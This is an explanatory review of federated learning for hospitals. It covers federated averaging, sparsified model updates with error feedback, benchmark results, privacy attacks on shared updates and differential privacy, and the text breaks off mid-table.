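# Federated learning in health care: privacy, communication cost and the limits of sparsified model updates

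## How hospitals train a shared model and what they send

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across several sites, which exchange model updates but keep their raw data. The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model's predictions fit known cases. In medicine, a site (a "client" in the technical literature) is a hospital or other institution that trains the model on its own records. The term comes from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Medical researchers have since applied it to outlining tumours, diagnosing disease from scans and making predictions from patient records.

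Hospitals want federated learning because most of them have too few cases to train a good model alone. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, explains that the total number of patients may be large, but their records are often split among many separate health systems. Rare diseases make the shortage worse, and a model trained on only one hospital's scanners and patients may do badly elsewhere. Training together can bring large gains. Shi, Li and Cai (2026), in *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, describe a study in which two institutions in different countries, with 906 abdominal CT scans between them, trained a model to outline the pancreas. Its average Dice score (the overlap between a predicted and a true region, from 0 to 1) was 0.73, compared with 0.60 and 0.65 for the models each institution trained alone.

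Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without copying their records to one place. *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action*, the Digital Health Discovery Platform's account of a Canadian project, lists what deters hospitals from such copying: it raises the risk of breaches and misuse, privacy rules are complex, and the hospital loses control over who uses the data. With federated learning, the records stay where they are, but some information about patients may still leave the hospital. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) warns against assuming that the data sites exchange, or the models they produce, are anonymous.

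### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. The server, a computer that coordinates the group, sends every site the current model. Each site trains that model on its own cases for a while and sends back an update, the list of changes in the weights. The server averages the updates, giving more say to sites with more cases, adds the average to the model and sends out the result. McMahan and colleagues named this procedure federated averaging. In symbols:

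$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{n_i}{n}\,\Delta_i, \qquad \Delta_i = w_t^{(i)} - w_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the model at the start of round $t$, and $w_t^{(i)}$ is the same model after site $i$ has trained it. $\Delta_i$ is site $i$'s update, $n_i$ is the number of cases at that site, and $n$ is the total number of cases across all $m$ sites.

Suppose hospital A has 6,000 cases, hospital B 3,000 and hospital C 1,000, and take a single weight that stands at 0.50 when the round begins. Local training moves it to 0.54 at A, 0.48 at B and 0.70 at C. The three updates for this weight are +0.04, −0.02 and +0.20, and the server computes

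$$0.50 + 0.6(0.04) + 0.3(-0.02) + 0.1(0.20) = 0.538.$$

It does the same for every other weight. A plain average across the hospitals would have given 0.573, because C's large change would have counted as much as A's small one.

The average is weighted so that, if each site takes just one training step on all its cases, the result is exactly the step a single computer would have taken on the pooled records. Once sites take many steps between rounds, the match is only approximate, and it is not obvious that averaging should work. McMahan and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Averaging two models that had started from different random weights gave a bad result. When both models had started from the same weights and then trained on different data, the average was better than either model. Every round therefore begins with the same model at every site.

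Weighting hospitals by their number of cases also gives large hospitals more influence over the shared model. Shi and colleagues describe a kidney-cancer study that instead used a rule with a fairness term, and accuracy at the site with the least data rose from 75.3% to 83.5%.

### Gradients, updates and whole models

Papers use "update" for several different things, and the differences matter for privacy.

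The simplest update a site can send is a single gradient, which lists, for each weight, how fast the model's error would change if that weight rose slightly. The site computes the gradient once on its cases and sends it to the server, which takes the training step. This uses more rounds than necessary, so in federated averaging a site takes many steps before it reports. If each site goes through its cases five times in batches of 50, hospital A takes 600 steps per round and hospital C takes 100. Each site's update is the sum of the changes made in its steps. McMahan and colleagues found that taking many steps per round cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

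In other systems, hospitals return the full retrained weights, as those in Heidelberg and Utrecht did in *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026), a project to outline children's organs for radiotherapy. Full weights reveal at least as much as a list of changes, because the server can subtract the model it sent out from the weights it gets back and recover the update exactly.

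A single gradient gives an attacker the most direct view of the data. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that someone who knows the previous model and one site's gradient may be able to infer a training example, which is called gradient inversion. McMahan and colleagues thought the sum of many gradients was harder to attack, though still vulnerable. They also noted that if a model's input is a list of the words in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. If a hospital model takes diagnosis codes as input, the positions of the non-zero entries could similarly reveal which codes occur among the cases in a batch, even without the entries' values.

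### Sending part of an update

Sparsification means sending only some entries of an update and treating the rest as zero. The most common rule, top-k, keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values out of the update's $d$ entries. The fraction $k/d$ is called the density.

If hospital A's change of +0.04 in the example is too small to be included in its list, the server treats the change as zero, and the result is 0.514 instead of 0.538. The weight itself stays in the model. Papers on pruning share much of their vocabulary with papers on sparsified updates, but pruning sets weights of the model itself to zero, so that the final model is sparse too. It would change this weight from 0.50 to 0 and keep it there.

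Sparsification only makes sense when sites send changes to the weights rather than the full weights. If hospital A left out a full weight and the server read it as zero, the server would compute 0.3(0.48) + 0.1(0.70) = 0.214, less than half the weight that any hospital's training produced.

A full update for a model of 1.2 million 32-bit weights takes up 4.8 MB. At 1% density, a site sends only 12,000 entries, but it must also send each entry's position so the server knows where it belongs. Each position takes 21 bits, since 20 bits can number only about 1.05 million positions. With 53 bits per entry, the message is about 80 kB, which is about 60 times smaller than the full update rather than 100 times. In this format, a sparse message becomes larger than the full update once density passes about 60%.

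The journey back saves less. If the three hospitals each pick a different 1% of entries, the averaged update has a density of 3%.

### A few hospitals or millions of phones

Most early work on federated learning had phones in mind, and some of its assumptions do not carry over. Avent and colleagues call the two settings "cross-silo" and "cross-device", and give these typical figures:

| | Hospitals and other organisations | Phones |
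|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
| Taking part in one round | potentially every site | 50 to 5,000 |
| Memory between rounds | yes | no, since a phone probably takes part only once |
| Dropouts | sites are relatively reliable | 5% or more per round |
| Main bottleneck | computation or communication | often communication |

The row on memory matters for sparsification because many sparse methods rely on error feedback, which means storing the entries left out in one round and adding them to the next update. A hospital that takes part in every round can do this, but a phone that takes part only once can't, because it never sends another update.

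Hospitals also usually have more bandwidth than phones. McMahan and colleagues assumed that a phone could upload at 1 MB per second or less, and only while it was charging and on free wi-fi. At 1 MB per second, the 4.8 MB update above takes about five seconds to upload. It would be a negligible load on a hospital's ordinary business connection, but updates to models with hundreds of millions of weights would take much longer to send.

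Having few participants also changes the privacy problem. An average over three hospitals hides each one rather poorly compared with an average over 5,000 phones. But a hospital holds data on thousands of people, while a phone usually holds one person's, so in medicine protecting a site is a different aim from protecting a patient.

Trust also has a different basis. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on federations of organisations, many of them in health care. All the deployments they heard about relied on legal contracts and one trusted coordinator. Few interviewees named communication efficiency as a major challenge, although much of the research literature is about it. Twenty-one interviews, ten of them with people who build federated platforms, cannot establish how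 often bandwidth is a real constraint, but they suggest that researchers have assumed hospitals share a problem found in phones without checking whether they do.

### Patients who differ between sites

Federated learning faces the same difficulty on phones and in hospitals: the data are heterogeneous, meaning that their distribution differs between sites. Researchers also call such data "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed). Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Large Models in Medical Imaging*, trace the differences in medical images to several causes. Populations vary in age, sex and ethnicity. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, and CT and MRI machines run on different settings. A specialist hospital also sees the diseases it specializes in far more often than a general hospital does.

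When hospitals have different patients, each site's training pulls the model towards its own, and the more steps a site takes between rounds, the further its copy drifts from the others. The largest changes may also be in different parts of the model at each hospital, so top-k sparsification may keep different entries at each.

How much this harms the model varies, and some real differences are mild. In *Insights on Developing a Federated Machine Learning Prediction Model*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues used Danish and Norwegian registries to predict death within a year of surgery for colorectal cancer. They measured how well each model ranked patients who died above those who survived, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Norwegian model scored 0.802 on Norwegian patients and 0.784 on Danish ones, while the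 federated model scored 0.791 and 0.805. Wiqvist and colleagues conclude that federation improves generalisability. However, the Danish model alone scored practically the same as the federated one, at 0.791 and 0.806, and the confidence intervals overlap, so Norwegian hospitals could have used the Danish model and done as well.

Practitioners seem less worried about heterogeneity than theorists are. The people Kuo and colleagues interviewed talked about unequal amounts of data at least as much as about heterogeneity, mainly because a hospital with few cases gains more from the federation than it contributes.

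### Who can see an update

The server has access to the most information. In plain federated averaging, it receives every hospital's update separately in every round, and it has the model from which each update started. Avent and colleagues distinguish an "honest-but-curious" operator, who follows the rules but reads whatever arrives, from a malicious one, who also tampers with the training.

Each hospital normally sees only the averaged model, but it can subtract its own contribution. With two hospitals, this leaves the other's update, scaled by that hospital's share of the cases. With three, it leaves a mix of the other two hospitals' updates.

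An eavesdropper on the network learns little if the sites use standard encryption. But hospitals may have to send their weights through an intermediate service, which also needs protection. For example, firewalls blocked a direct connection between Heidelberg and Utrecht, so Heidelberg uploaded its weights to a cloud storage service called SURFdrive, and a program in Utrecht fetched them and passed them to the server.

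Someone who has only the final model never sees an update but may still try membership inference, working out whether the training data included a given person's record. In a study of one disease, a positive answer may reveal that person's diagnosis.

Differential privacy, one of three common defences, is a mathematical bound on how much one record or one site can change what a system releases. The bound is stated with a privacy budget, ε, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. Systems meet the bound by adding random noise.

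Secure aggregation is a protocol that gives the server the sum of the updates without revealing any individual update. In a common design, each site masks its update by adding random numbers that cancel out when the updates are summed.

Homomorphic encryption lets the server add the hospitals' updates without decrypting them. If the server held the decryption key, it could read each hospital's update, so the hospitals must share the key among themselves or trust a third party with it.

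Secure aggregation and homomorphic encryption hide each hospital's updates from the server, but they do not limit what the final model can reveal about the training data. Differential privacy can limit this by adding noise, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

### From simulation to working federations

Most published studies of federated learning in medicine have only simulated it. Researchers typically split one dataset into pieces on a single computer and treat each piece as a hospital. *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare* (Santos and Keane, 2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 5 to show how close a study comes to real federation. Level 1 is the artificial split. At Level 2, the data come from several hospitals but were first gathered in one place. Real federation begins at Level 3, where separate institutions keep their records and exchange only model updates. Level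 5 would be continuous training inside live clinical systems.

Santos and Keane cite a 2024 review in which only 5.2% of studies involved real clinical application. Later counts are a little higher. Of the 68 cancer-imaging studies that Shi and colleagues reviewed, six trained across real distributed sites, and only twelve tested their models on outside data. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a systematic review, puts real-world clinical deployment at 13% of studies. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* reports that 9 of 22 studies used real multi-site data, though data from several sites may still be Level 2. The reviews cover different fields and count different things, so they don't show a trend, but in all of them working federations are a small minority.

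Working federated systems are becoming easier to find, however. The largest recent example is the Cancer AI Alliance, in which four American cancer centres share a federated platform. The platform began with eight projects and data from more than a million patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer AI Alliance debuts cancer research platform*. One member, Fred Hutch (2026) in Seattle, describes a project to predict which patients with cancer in their bones should have early radiation. Each centre will train the model on about 70% of its own records and test it on the rest. In March 2026 the model was still some months from running. The Canadian platform was still in development in October.

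A hospital deployment for predicting iron deficiency kept its updates small without sparsification. In *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (2026), each hospital keeps a large, fixed model that turns blood-test data into a compact summary, and the federation trains only a small classifier that uses these summaries. Sending the large model instead would have meant transmitting about a thousand times as many numbers per round.

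Simulations can measure accuracy and count bytes, but they leave out firewalls, contracts and slow machines. Shi and colleagues mention a melanoma study across real sites in which experiments took several days because there were many images and the sites had unequal computing resources. Smaller updates would not have solved either problem. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) suggests that hospitals deciding whether to join should start from a shared model if they have little data, and rely more on local training as their own records accumulate.

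Of the 68 studies in cancer imaging, 36 did nothing to protect privacy beyond keeping the data local. Sixteen shared only partial information, such as selected parts of a model, while seven used differential privacy and six used homomorphic encryption. Shi and colleagues note that partial sharing exposes less information and reduces the amount of data sent, but does not necessarily provide a formal privacy guarantee.

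Researchers disagree about whether hospitals should sparsify their updates. Supporters of sparsification hold that sending a small, well-chosen part of each update saves bandwidth and gives an attacker less information to exploit, with little loss of accuracy. Supporters of formal guarantees reply that leaving numbers out doesn't guarantee any limit on what the remaining ones reveal, so patients need differential privacy, cryptography or both, however few numbers a hospital sends. Others doubt that the size of updates limits many hospital federations. Where it does, they would rather send fewer bits per number, run fewer rounds or train a smaller part of the model.

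## The case for sending a small part of each update

Supporters of sparsification argue that most entries of an update barely matter, and that sending fewer entries gives an attacker less information and requires less noise or encryption.

In any one round of training, some weights change a lot and many hardly change at all. If 12,000 of the 1.2 million entries in an update account for most of the change, a hospital that sends the whole update uses nearly all its bandwidth on entries that make little difference to the model.

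The privacy argument is that a small part of an update gives an attacker too little information to reconstruct a patient's record exactly. In gradient inversion, an attacker looks for a record that would have produced the update, and each entry is a condition that the record must meet. A greyscale scan of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 unknown values. A full update of 1.2 million entries supplies far more conditions than that, but an update at 1% density supplies only 12,000, too few to determine every pixel. An attacker can make up part of the shortfall by knowing what scans look like, and the largest entries may be the most informative, so only experiments with real attacks can show how much protection sparsification gives.

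If a site adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each number for differential privacy, the total squared noise is $d\sigma^2$ for a full update of $d$ numbers and $k\sigma^2$ for a sparse update of $k$ numbers. At 1% density, the sparse total is a hundredth of the full one. Encrypting 12,000 numbers also takes less work than encrypting 1.2 million. However, the choice of entries also depends on the patients' records, so a scheme that protects only the values leaves the positions exposed. Protecting the positions as well offsets part of these reductions in noise and work.

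### Selective sharing in 2015

In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (2015), Shokri and Shmatikov proposed sharing only part of an update, a year before McMahan and colleagues introduced federated averaging. The paper's main examples included medical institutions that could not pool their records.

In their system, each participant downloads the latest weights from a server and trains for one pass over its own data. It then calculates how much each weight has changed and uploads a chosen share of the changes, either the largest or a random sample of those above a threshold. Before uploading, the participant trims any change that exceeds a set limit, and it can also add noise. The server adds the uploaded changes to the shared weights. Participants can take turns or upload whenever they are ready.

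The best-known results are for recognising handwritten digits. Accuracy was 99.14% when participants sent 10% of their changes and 98.71% when they sent 1%, compared with 99.17% for ordinary training on all the data and 93.16% for a participant training alone. Recognising house numbers in photographs is harder. Accuracy on that task was 93.12% with 10% of the changes and 89.86% with 1%, compared with 92.99% for training on all the data and 81.82% for training alone. With only 0.1% of the changes, it fell to 74.81%, which is worse than training alone.

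Shokri and Shmatikov present these results in their introduction as coming from participants who share their changes, but the results match a table for a single learner that updated only some of its weights at each step. In their experiments with 30 to 150 participants, each holding 1% of the images, sharing even 1% of the changes gave better accuracy than training alone. Accuracy nearly matched that of training on pooled data when the participants took turns.

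Shokri and Shmatikov claimed that their system gave much stronger privacy than any existing approach, even without added protection, because information could leak only indirectly, through a small fraction of the weights. They recognised that both the values and the choice of entries could leak information, and offered a version that protected both with differential privacy. Two years later, Phong, Aono and colleagues pointed out in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (2017) that the original system could leak participants' data to an honest-but-curious server.

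### How a site chooses what to send

Suppose a hospital's update has eight entries:

$$(0.30,\ -0.05,\ 0.02,\ -0.40,\ 0.10,\ 0.00,\ -0.15,\ 0.08)$$

With **top-k** and $k = 2$, the site sends 0.30 at position 1 and −0.40 at position 4, a density of 25%.

With **random-k**, the site picks the $k$ positions at random. If it draws positions 2 and 6, it sends −0.05 and 0.00, which is almost nothing. Because the positions are random, they reveal nothing about the patients, and the site doesn't have to send them if it and the server generate them from the same random seed. Some versions multiply the chosen entries by $d/k$ so that the average over many draws equals the full update. *Sparsified SGD with Memory* (Stich, Cordonnier and Jaggi, 2018) explains that this scaling also raises the bound on the variance by a factor of $d/k$, so at 1% density training may need 100 times as many steps.

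**Thresholding** means sending every entry whose absolute value is above a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.11, the hospital sends 0.30, −0.40 and −0.15. This needs no sorting, but the message size varies from round to round, and if the limit is too high, the hospital may send hardly anything.

*SpaFL* (Kim, Saad and colleagues, 2024) gives each neuron or filter (a group of weights that work together) its own pruning threshold. A site prunes the whole group if its average absolute weight falls below that threshold. The sites learn the thresholds during training and exchange only those, which number at most 1% of the weights. Kim and colleagues report higher accuracy than federated averaging while using 0.17% of the communication. But the weights never leave the sites, so each site has its own model, which does not suit hospitals that want one shared clinical model.

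With a **fixed mask**, the sites agree beforehand which positions they will use throughout training. They exchange the positions only once, and every site's entries line up. To choose the mask, one site can run a method such as SNIP or GraSP, which uses gradients at the start of training to estimate which weights matter. Every site then prunes the rest. Stripelis, Gupta and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Federated Progressive Sparsification (Purge-Merge-Tune)+* and found that accuracy dropped substantially, especially when sites held different classes of images. They attribute this to the mask, which came from one randomly selected site whose data may not have resembled the others'. A mask chosen at a children's hospital could similarly leave out weights that matter for elderly patients.

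**Progressive pruning** starts from the full model and removes more weights as training goes on. In the main version that Stripelis and colleagues propose, the server averages the sites' models, sets the smallest weights to zero and sends out what remains. The sites then train the remaining weights, which can make up for the loss, before the server prunes again. A pruned weight never comes back. If the server prunes in every round, the share of weights it has removed by round $t$ is

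$$s_t = S_T + (S_0 - S_T)\left(1 - \frac{t - t_0}{T - t_0}\right)^n$$

where $S_0$ and $S_T$ are the initial and final shares, $t_0$ is the round in which pruning begins, $T$ is the last round and $n$ sets the pace. Stripelis and colleagues use $n = 3$. If the server starts from the full model and aims to remove 95% of the weights in 200 rounds, density is 45% after 50 rounds, 17% after 100 and 6% after 150.

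The dense early rounds limit the savings. The average density over the whole run is about 29%, and with $n = 3$ it cannot fall below 25% however small the final model is, so the total saving is at most fourfold. In measurements on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a final density of 5% cut how many numbers were exchanged by a factor of 3.4, and accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 75.0% for the full model. A final density of 1% raised that factor only to 3.8, and accuracy fell to 70%.

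### Carrying over what was left out

Plain top-k can ignore a weight for ever. If its change is always a little too small to make the list, the server never hears of it, even if the changes all point the same way and would add up to something large. Error feedback prevents this. Here are two rounds for the same hospital, with $k = 2$:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
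| **Round 1:** new update | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 0.08 |
| Sent | 0.30 | | | −0.40 | | | | |
| Stored | 0 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 0.08 |
| **Round 2:** new update | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.03 | −0.12 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.14 | 0.02 |
| New update plus store | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.12 | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.29 | 0.10 |
| Sent | | | | | 0.19 | | −0.29 | |
| Stored | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 |

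The entry at position 5 is only the fourth largest in each new update, so plain top-k would not have sent it in either round. With error feedback, the two changes add up to 0.19 and the site sends them together. The site holds back the change at position 4, although plain top-k would have sent its −0.12 in round 2. At every position, what the site has sent plus what it still stores equals the total change that training produced, so error feedback delays changes but does not lose them.

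### Why error feedback restores convergence

The theory rests on a simple property of top-k, called contraction. If $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of an update $x$, then

$$\lVert x - \mathrm{top}_k(x)\rVert^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert x\rVert^2.$$

The left side is the squared error, the sum of squares of the entries that the site leaves out. Random-k leaves out each entry with probability $1 - k/d$, so on average it loses exactly that share of the squared norm. Top-k leaves out the smallest entries, so it loses no more than any other choice of $k$ entries, and the bound therefore holds.

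In round 1 above, the bound allows top-k to lose 75% of the squared norm, but the six entries left out hold only 14% of it. Top-k reaches the bound only when all entries are the same size. At 1% density the bound allows a loss of 99%, so it guarantees almost nothing about a single round. The claim that most entries barely matter therefore depends on how unevenly sized the entries in real updates are, which researchers have to measure.

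With error feedback, even this weak guarantee is enough. Stich and colleagues compare the real model with an imaginary one that receives every update in full. The gap between the two always equals the unsent remainder, the part of its updates that the site has stored for later. Each time the site sends, top-k clears at least a fraction $k/d$ of the squared norm of the sum of the remainder and the new update, so the remainder levels off at a size proportional to $d/k$ times the size of a training step. The steps get smaller as training goes on, so the remainder shrinks and the real model approaches the imaginary one.

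After $T$ steps, the remaining error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{G^2}{\mu T} + \frac{d^2}{k^2}\,\frac{G^2\kappa}{\mu T^2} + \frac{d^3}{k^3}\,\frac{G^2}{\mu T^3}.$$

Here $G$ bounds the size of the gradients, while $\mu$ and $\kappa$ describe the shape of the problem. The term $G^2/\mu T$ is the rate of ordinary training and does not depend on the density. The other terms do, but they shrink faster and matter little after roughly $(d/k)\sqrt{\kappa}$ steps. At 1% density, sparse training takes about $100\sqrt{\kappa}$ steps to match the rate of ordinary training.

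Stich and colleagues tested the method on a simple classifier with 2,000 weights. Sending one entry per step cut communication about a thousandfold without slowing convergence, and top-k consistently beat random-k. However, their proof covers training on a single machine with a loss function that has one lowest point. This classifier has such a loss function, but neural networks don't, and federated learning involves many sites.

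### What weakens error feedback

In a federation, the entries a site stores go out of date because the site computed them from a model that the server has since replaced. *SA-PEF* (Redie, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) analyses how this affects training.

Many local steps make the problem worse because each site's copy moves further from the shared model before the site sends its update. If the step size stays fixed, some error remains however many rounds the federation runs. The part of this error caused by differences between the sites' data grows with the square of the number of local steps. Adding sites averages out the noise from training on small batches, but does not remove the error from the stored entries.

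If a site skips a round, its stored entries are even older when it returns. Skipped rounds also slow training. If half the sites take part in each round, 200 rounds achieve about as much as 100 rounds with every site.

For hospitals, which can usually take part in every round, heterogeneous data are the bigger problem. Each site accumulates unsent changes that suit its own patients, and when it sends them, they move the shared model in a direction that other sites may not need. Late in training, a site may also fill its small allowance with old, minor entries instead of new ones.

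The guarantees are weaker here too. In Redie and colleagues' analysis of ordinary error feedback, the bound on the store contains a factor of $2(1 - k/d)$, which must be below 1 to keep the store under control. That requires a density above 50%, far more than people want to send, so the analysis gives no guarantee at 1% or 10%. The requirement may come from a loose inequality in the proof, since training works in practice at densities well below 50%.

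In their own method, SA-PEF (step-ahead partial error feedback), a site moves its copy of the model by 85% of the stored amount before training, as if the server had already applied that part, and adds only the remaining 15% to its next update. This brings the factor well below 1 at any density, provided the local steps are small. The theorem has a further condition, which Redie and colleagues call conservative, and their example of meeting it corresponds to a density of 99.5%.

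### Why the download is denser than the uploads

The server has to send back every entry that at least one site changed. If $m$ sites each pick a fraction $k/d$ of the entries independently at random, the expected density of the combined update is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)^m,$$

so ten sites at 10% density produce a download of about 65%. With top-k, sites tend to agree on some of the large entries, so the real figure is lower. Guastella, Sani and colleagues (2025), in *SparsyFed*, measured it with ten sites per round, each uploading at 10% density. Early in training, the density of the combined model rose above 17% with plain top-k, and above 53% with an earlier method called ZeroFL, in which weights that a site has pruned can grow back. A hospital that has missed several rounds needs all the changes made since its last download, which are denser still.

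Many papers leave out downloads. Redie and colleagues, for example, count only uploads. Shokri and Shmatikov's participants normally downloaded the whole model. In their example of 90 participants uploading 10% of their changes, the uploads come to about 5 MB per pass through the data and the downloads to about 50 MB. Shokri and Shmatikov report 38.5 and 385 megabytes, but their multiplication gives those figures in megabits.

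If sites prune their own copies of the model, few weights are zero at every site, so the averaged model is no longer sparse. A fixed mask avoids this problem because every site uses the same positions, and pruning at the server avoids it too. Stripelis and colleagues solve it with a vote in which the server keeps a weight only if at least half of the sites kept it. In a medical federation, such a vote could remove weights that matter only for one hospital's patients.

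*Complement Sparsification*, by Jiang and Borcea, has the server and the sites send different weights. The server sends the sites only the largest weights of the combined model. The sites train, but return only the weights that the server had set to zero. The server multiplies these by a constant to give them a better chance of surviving the next pruning, adds them to its sparse model and prunes again. Downloads contained 20–50% of the weights and uploads about 7–19%, with accuracy comparable to that of ordinary federated averaging.

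SparsyFed, a method from Guastella and colleagues, encourages sites to update the same weights. During training, each site raises the absolute values of its weights to a power greater than 1 and keeps their signs. Small weights then change little and large weights change a lot, so training concentrates on a few weights, largely the same ones at every site. Each site then applies top-k before it uploads. At 5% density, this cut total traffic in both directions by a factor of 19, close to the ideal 20. That figure counts only the values, so the true reduction in traffic is smaller once sites also send the positions of those values.

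### Results on standard benchmarks

Redie and colleagues tested SA-PEF on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. They divided the images among 100 simulated sites and trained for 200 rounds, with five local steps in each. In one setting, ten sites took part in each round and the data were moderately uneven. In the other, 50 sites took part and the data were very uneven. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs:

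| Method and density | CIFAR-10, 10 sites | CIFAR-10, 50 sites | CIFAR-100, 10 sites | CIFAR-100, 50 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full updates | 88.5 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 61.9 |
| SA-PEF, 10% | 82.7 | 68.5 | 54.5 | 60.6 |
| SA-PEF, 1% | 80.5 | 47.5 | 49.6 | 48.5 |
| Ordinary error feedback, 10% | 72.7 | 47.2 | 49.5 | 57.5 |
| Ordinary error feedback, 1% | 57.0 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 41.5 |

SA-PEF is clearly better than ordinary error feedback, but it does not preserve accuracy in general. At 10% density, it came within about a point of full updates when 50 sites took part, but lost six to eight points when only ten took part. At 1% density, it lost between 8 and 22 points. The table compares methods over equal numbers of rounds. For the same amount of uploaded data, the sparse methods are well ahead, since full updates send far more data per round. That comparison matters to a federation short of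 bandwidth, but one with a good connection would get a less accurate model by using sparse updates.

SparsyFed does better. Guastella and colleagues also used 100 simulated sites, with ten taking part in each round, and added Speech Commands, a set of recordings of 35 spoken words. They report sparsity as the share of zeros, so their 95% is a density of 5%. They compared SparsyFed with plain top-k and with FLASH, which fixes its mask after the first round. These are the accuracies at 5% density, in per cent:

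| Dataset and division | Full model | Plain top-k | FLASH | SparsyFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, moderately uneven | 83.7 | 74.7 | 79.4 | 82.6 |
| CIFAR-10, very uneven | 73.8 | 60.0 | 72.1 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-100, moderately uneven | 52.3 | 28.1 | 47.2 | 52.8 |
| CIFAR-100, very uneven | 48.3 | 11.5 | 44.3 | 48.3 |
| Speech Commands, moderately uneven | 91.5 | 78.6 | 84.9 | 89.1 |
| Speech Commands, very uneven | 80.2 | 57.4 | 71.3 | 75.5 |

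On the photographs, SparsyFed came within about a point of the full model or beat it. On speech it lost 2 to 5 points, so the claim of "negligible degradation" at this density holds only for the photographs. At 1% density it lost roughly 6 to 10 points on the photographs and 16 to 23 on speech. Plain top-k did badly on CIFAR-100, and its results varied so much between runs that some runs must have failed almost completely.

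How a site picks its entries, and what it does with the rest, therefore matters about as much as how many it sends. None of these datasets is clinical, though. The CIFAR images are 32 by 32 pixels and show everyday things such as cats and lorries, and the sites are random splits of one dataset. Hospitals therefore cannot use these tables to choose a safe density for a diagnostic model.

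## The case for formal privacy guarantees

Supporters of formal guarantees want a limit on what any attacker can learn, and they want it to follow from how the system computes what it releases. They don't accept the failure of known attacks as proof that an update is safe, because someone can store a hospital's update and try a better attack in ten years, when a diagnosis may still be sensitive.

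The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, warns in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model which withstands well-known attacks has shown resistance only to those attacks. Keeping data on site doesn't protect the trained model, so *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), a post by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, suggests adding differential privacy.

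### A bound on every attack

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same training, one with a given patient's record and one without it. Call the two datasets $D$ and $D'$, and let $M$ be the randomised procedure that turns data into a released update or model. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta,$$

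and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, often 0.00001.

A differential privacy guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, because any attack is a further calculation on the output. If every output is almost as likely without a patient's record as with it, no calculation can reliably tell whether the record was included, however much computing power or outside knowledge the attacker has.

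Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain person is in the data. Ignoring $\delta$, seeing the output can raise that probability to at most 52.5% with ε = 0.1 and 73% with ε = 1. With ε = 10 the limit is 99.995%, so the guarantee is very weak.

### Clipping, noise and the running total

To meet the bound, the system first limits how much any one contribution can matter. It measures the contribution's length $\lVert v\rVert$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and shrinks it if it is longer than a fixed bound $C$:

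$$\tilde v = v \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert v\rVert}\right).$$

The eight-entry update used earlier to illustrate top-k has a length of 0.54. With $C = 0.25$, clipping multiplies every entry by 0.46, so 0.30 becomes 0.14 and −0.40 becomes −0.19.

The system then adds up the clipped contributions and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry of the sum. A standard formula for the multiplier is

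$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

which gives 4.84 for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The noise on each entry is then nearly five times the greatest length that a whole contribution can have, so it drowns any single one. The model can still learn, because many contributions push in the same direction and the noise does not.

Every round releases new information, so ε has to cover the whole training run. The simplest method is to add up the ε values of the rounds, so that twenty rounds at ε = 1 give a total of 20, but this overstates the privacy loss. Twenty rounds of Gaussian noise with a noise multiplier of 4.84 reveal no more than one round with a multiplier smaller by a factor of √20, which is 1.08. An exact calculation for that single round gives a total ε of about 4.

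### Protecting a patient or a hospital

Differential privacy can be defined for any kind of contribution, and in medicine the obvious choices are one patient's record or one hospital's whole update. To protect a patient, each hospital clips the gradient from each patient's record before adding the gradients up. To protect a hospital, the system clips the hospital's whole update, so that the result would look much the same if that hospital had never joined. Protecting hospitals also protects patients, since removing one patient changes no more than one hospital's update.

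With ten hospitals, the stronger guarantee is very expensive. The noise has to hide one contribution, and its size doesn't depend on how many there are, so averaging over more contributions dilutes it. For a model of 1.2 million weights with σ = 4.84, the noise vector added to the sum has a length of about 5,300$C$. After averaging, it looks like this:

| Whom the noise protects | Contributions averaged | Length of the noise |
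|---|---|---|
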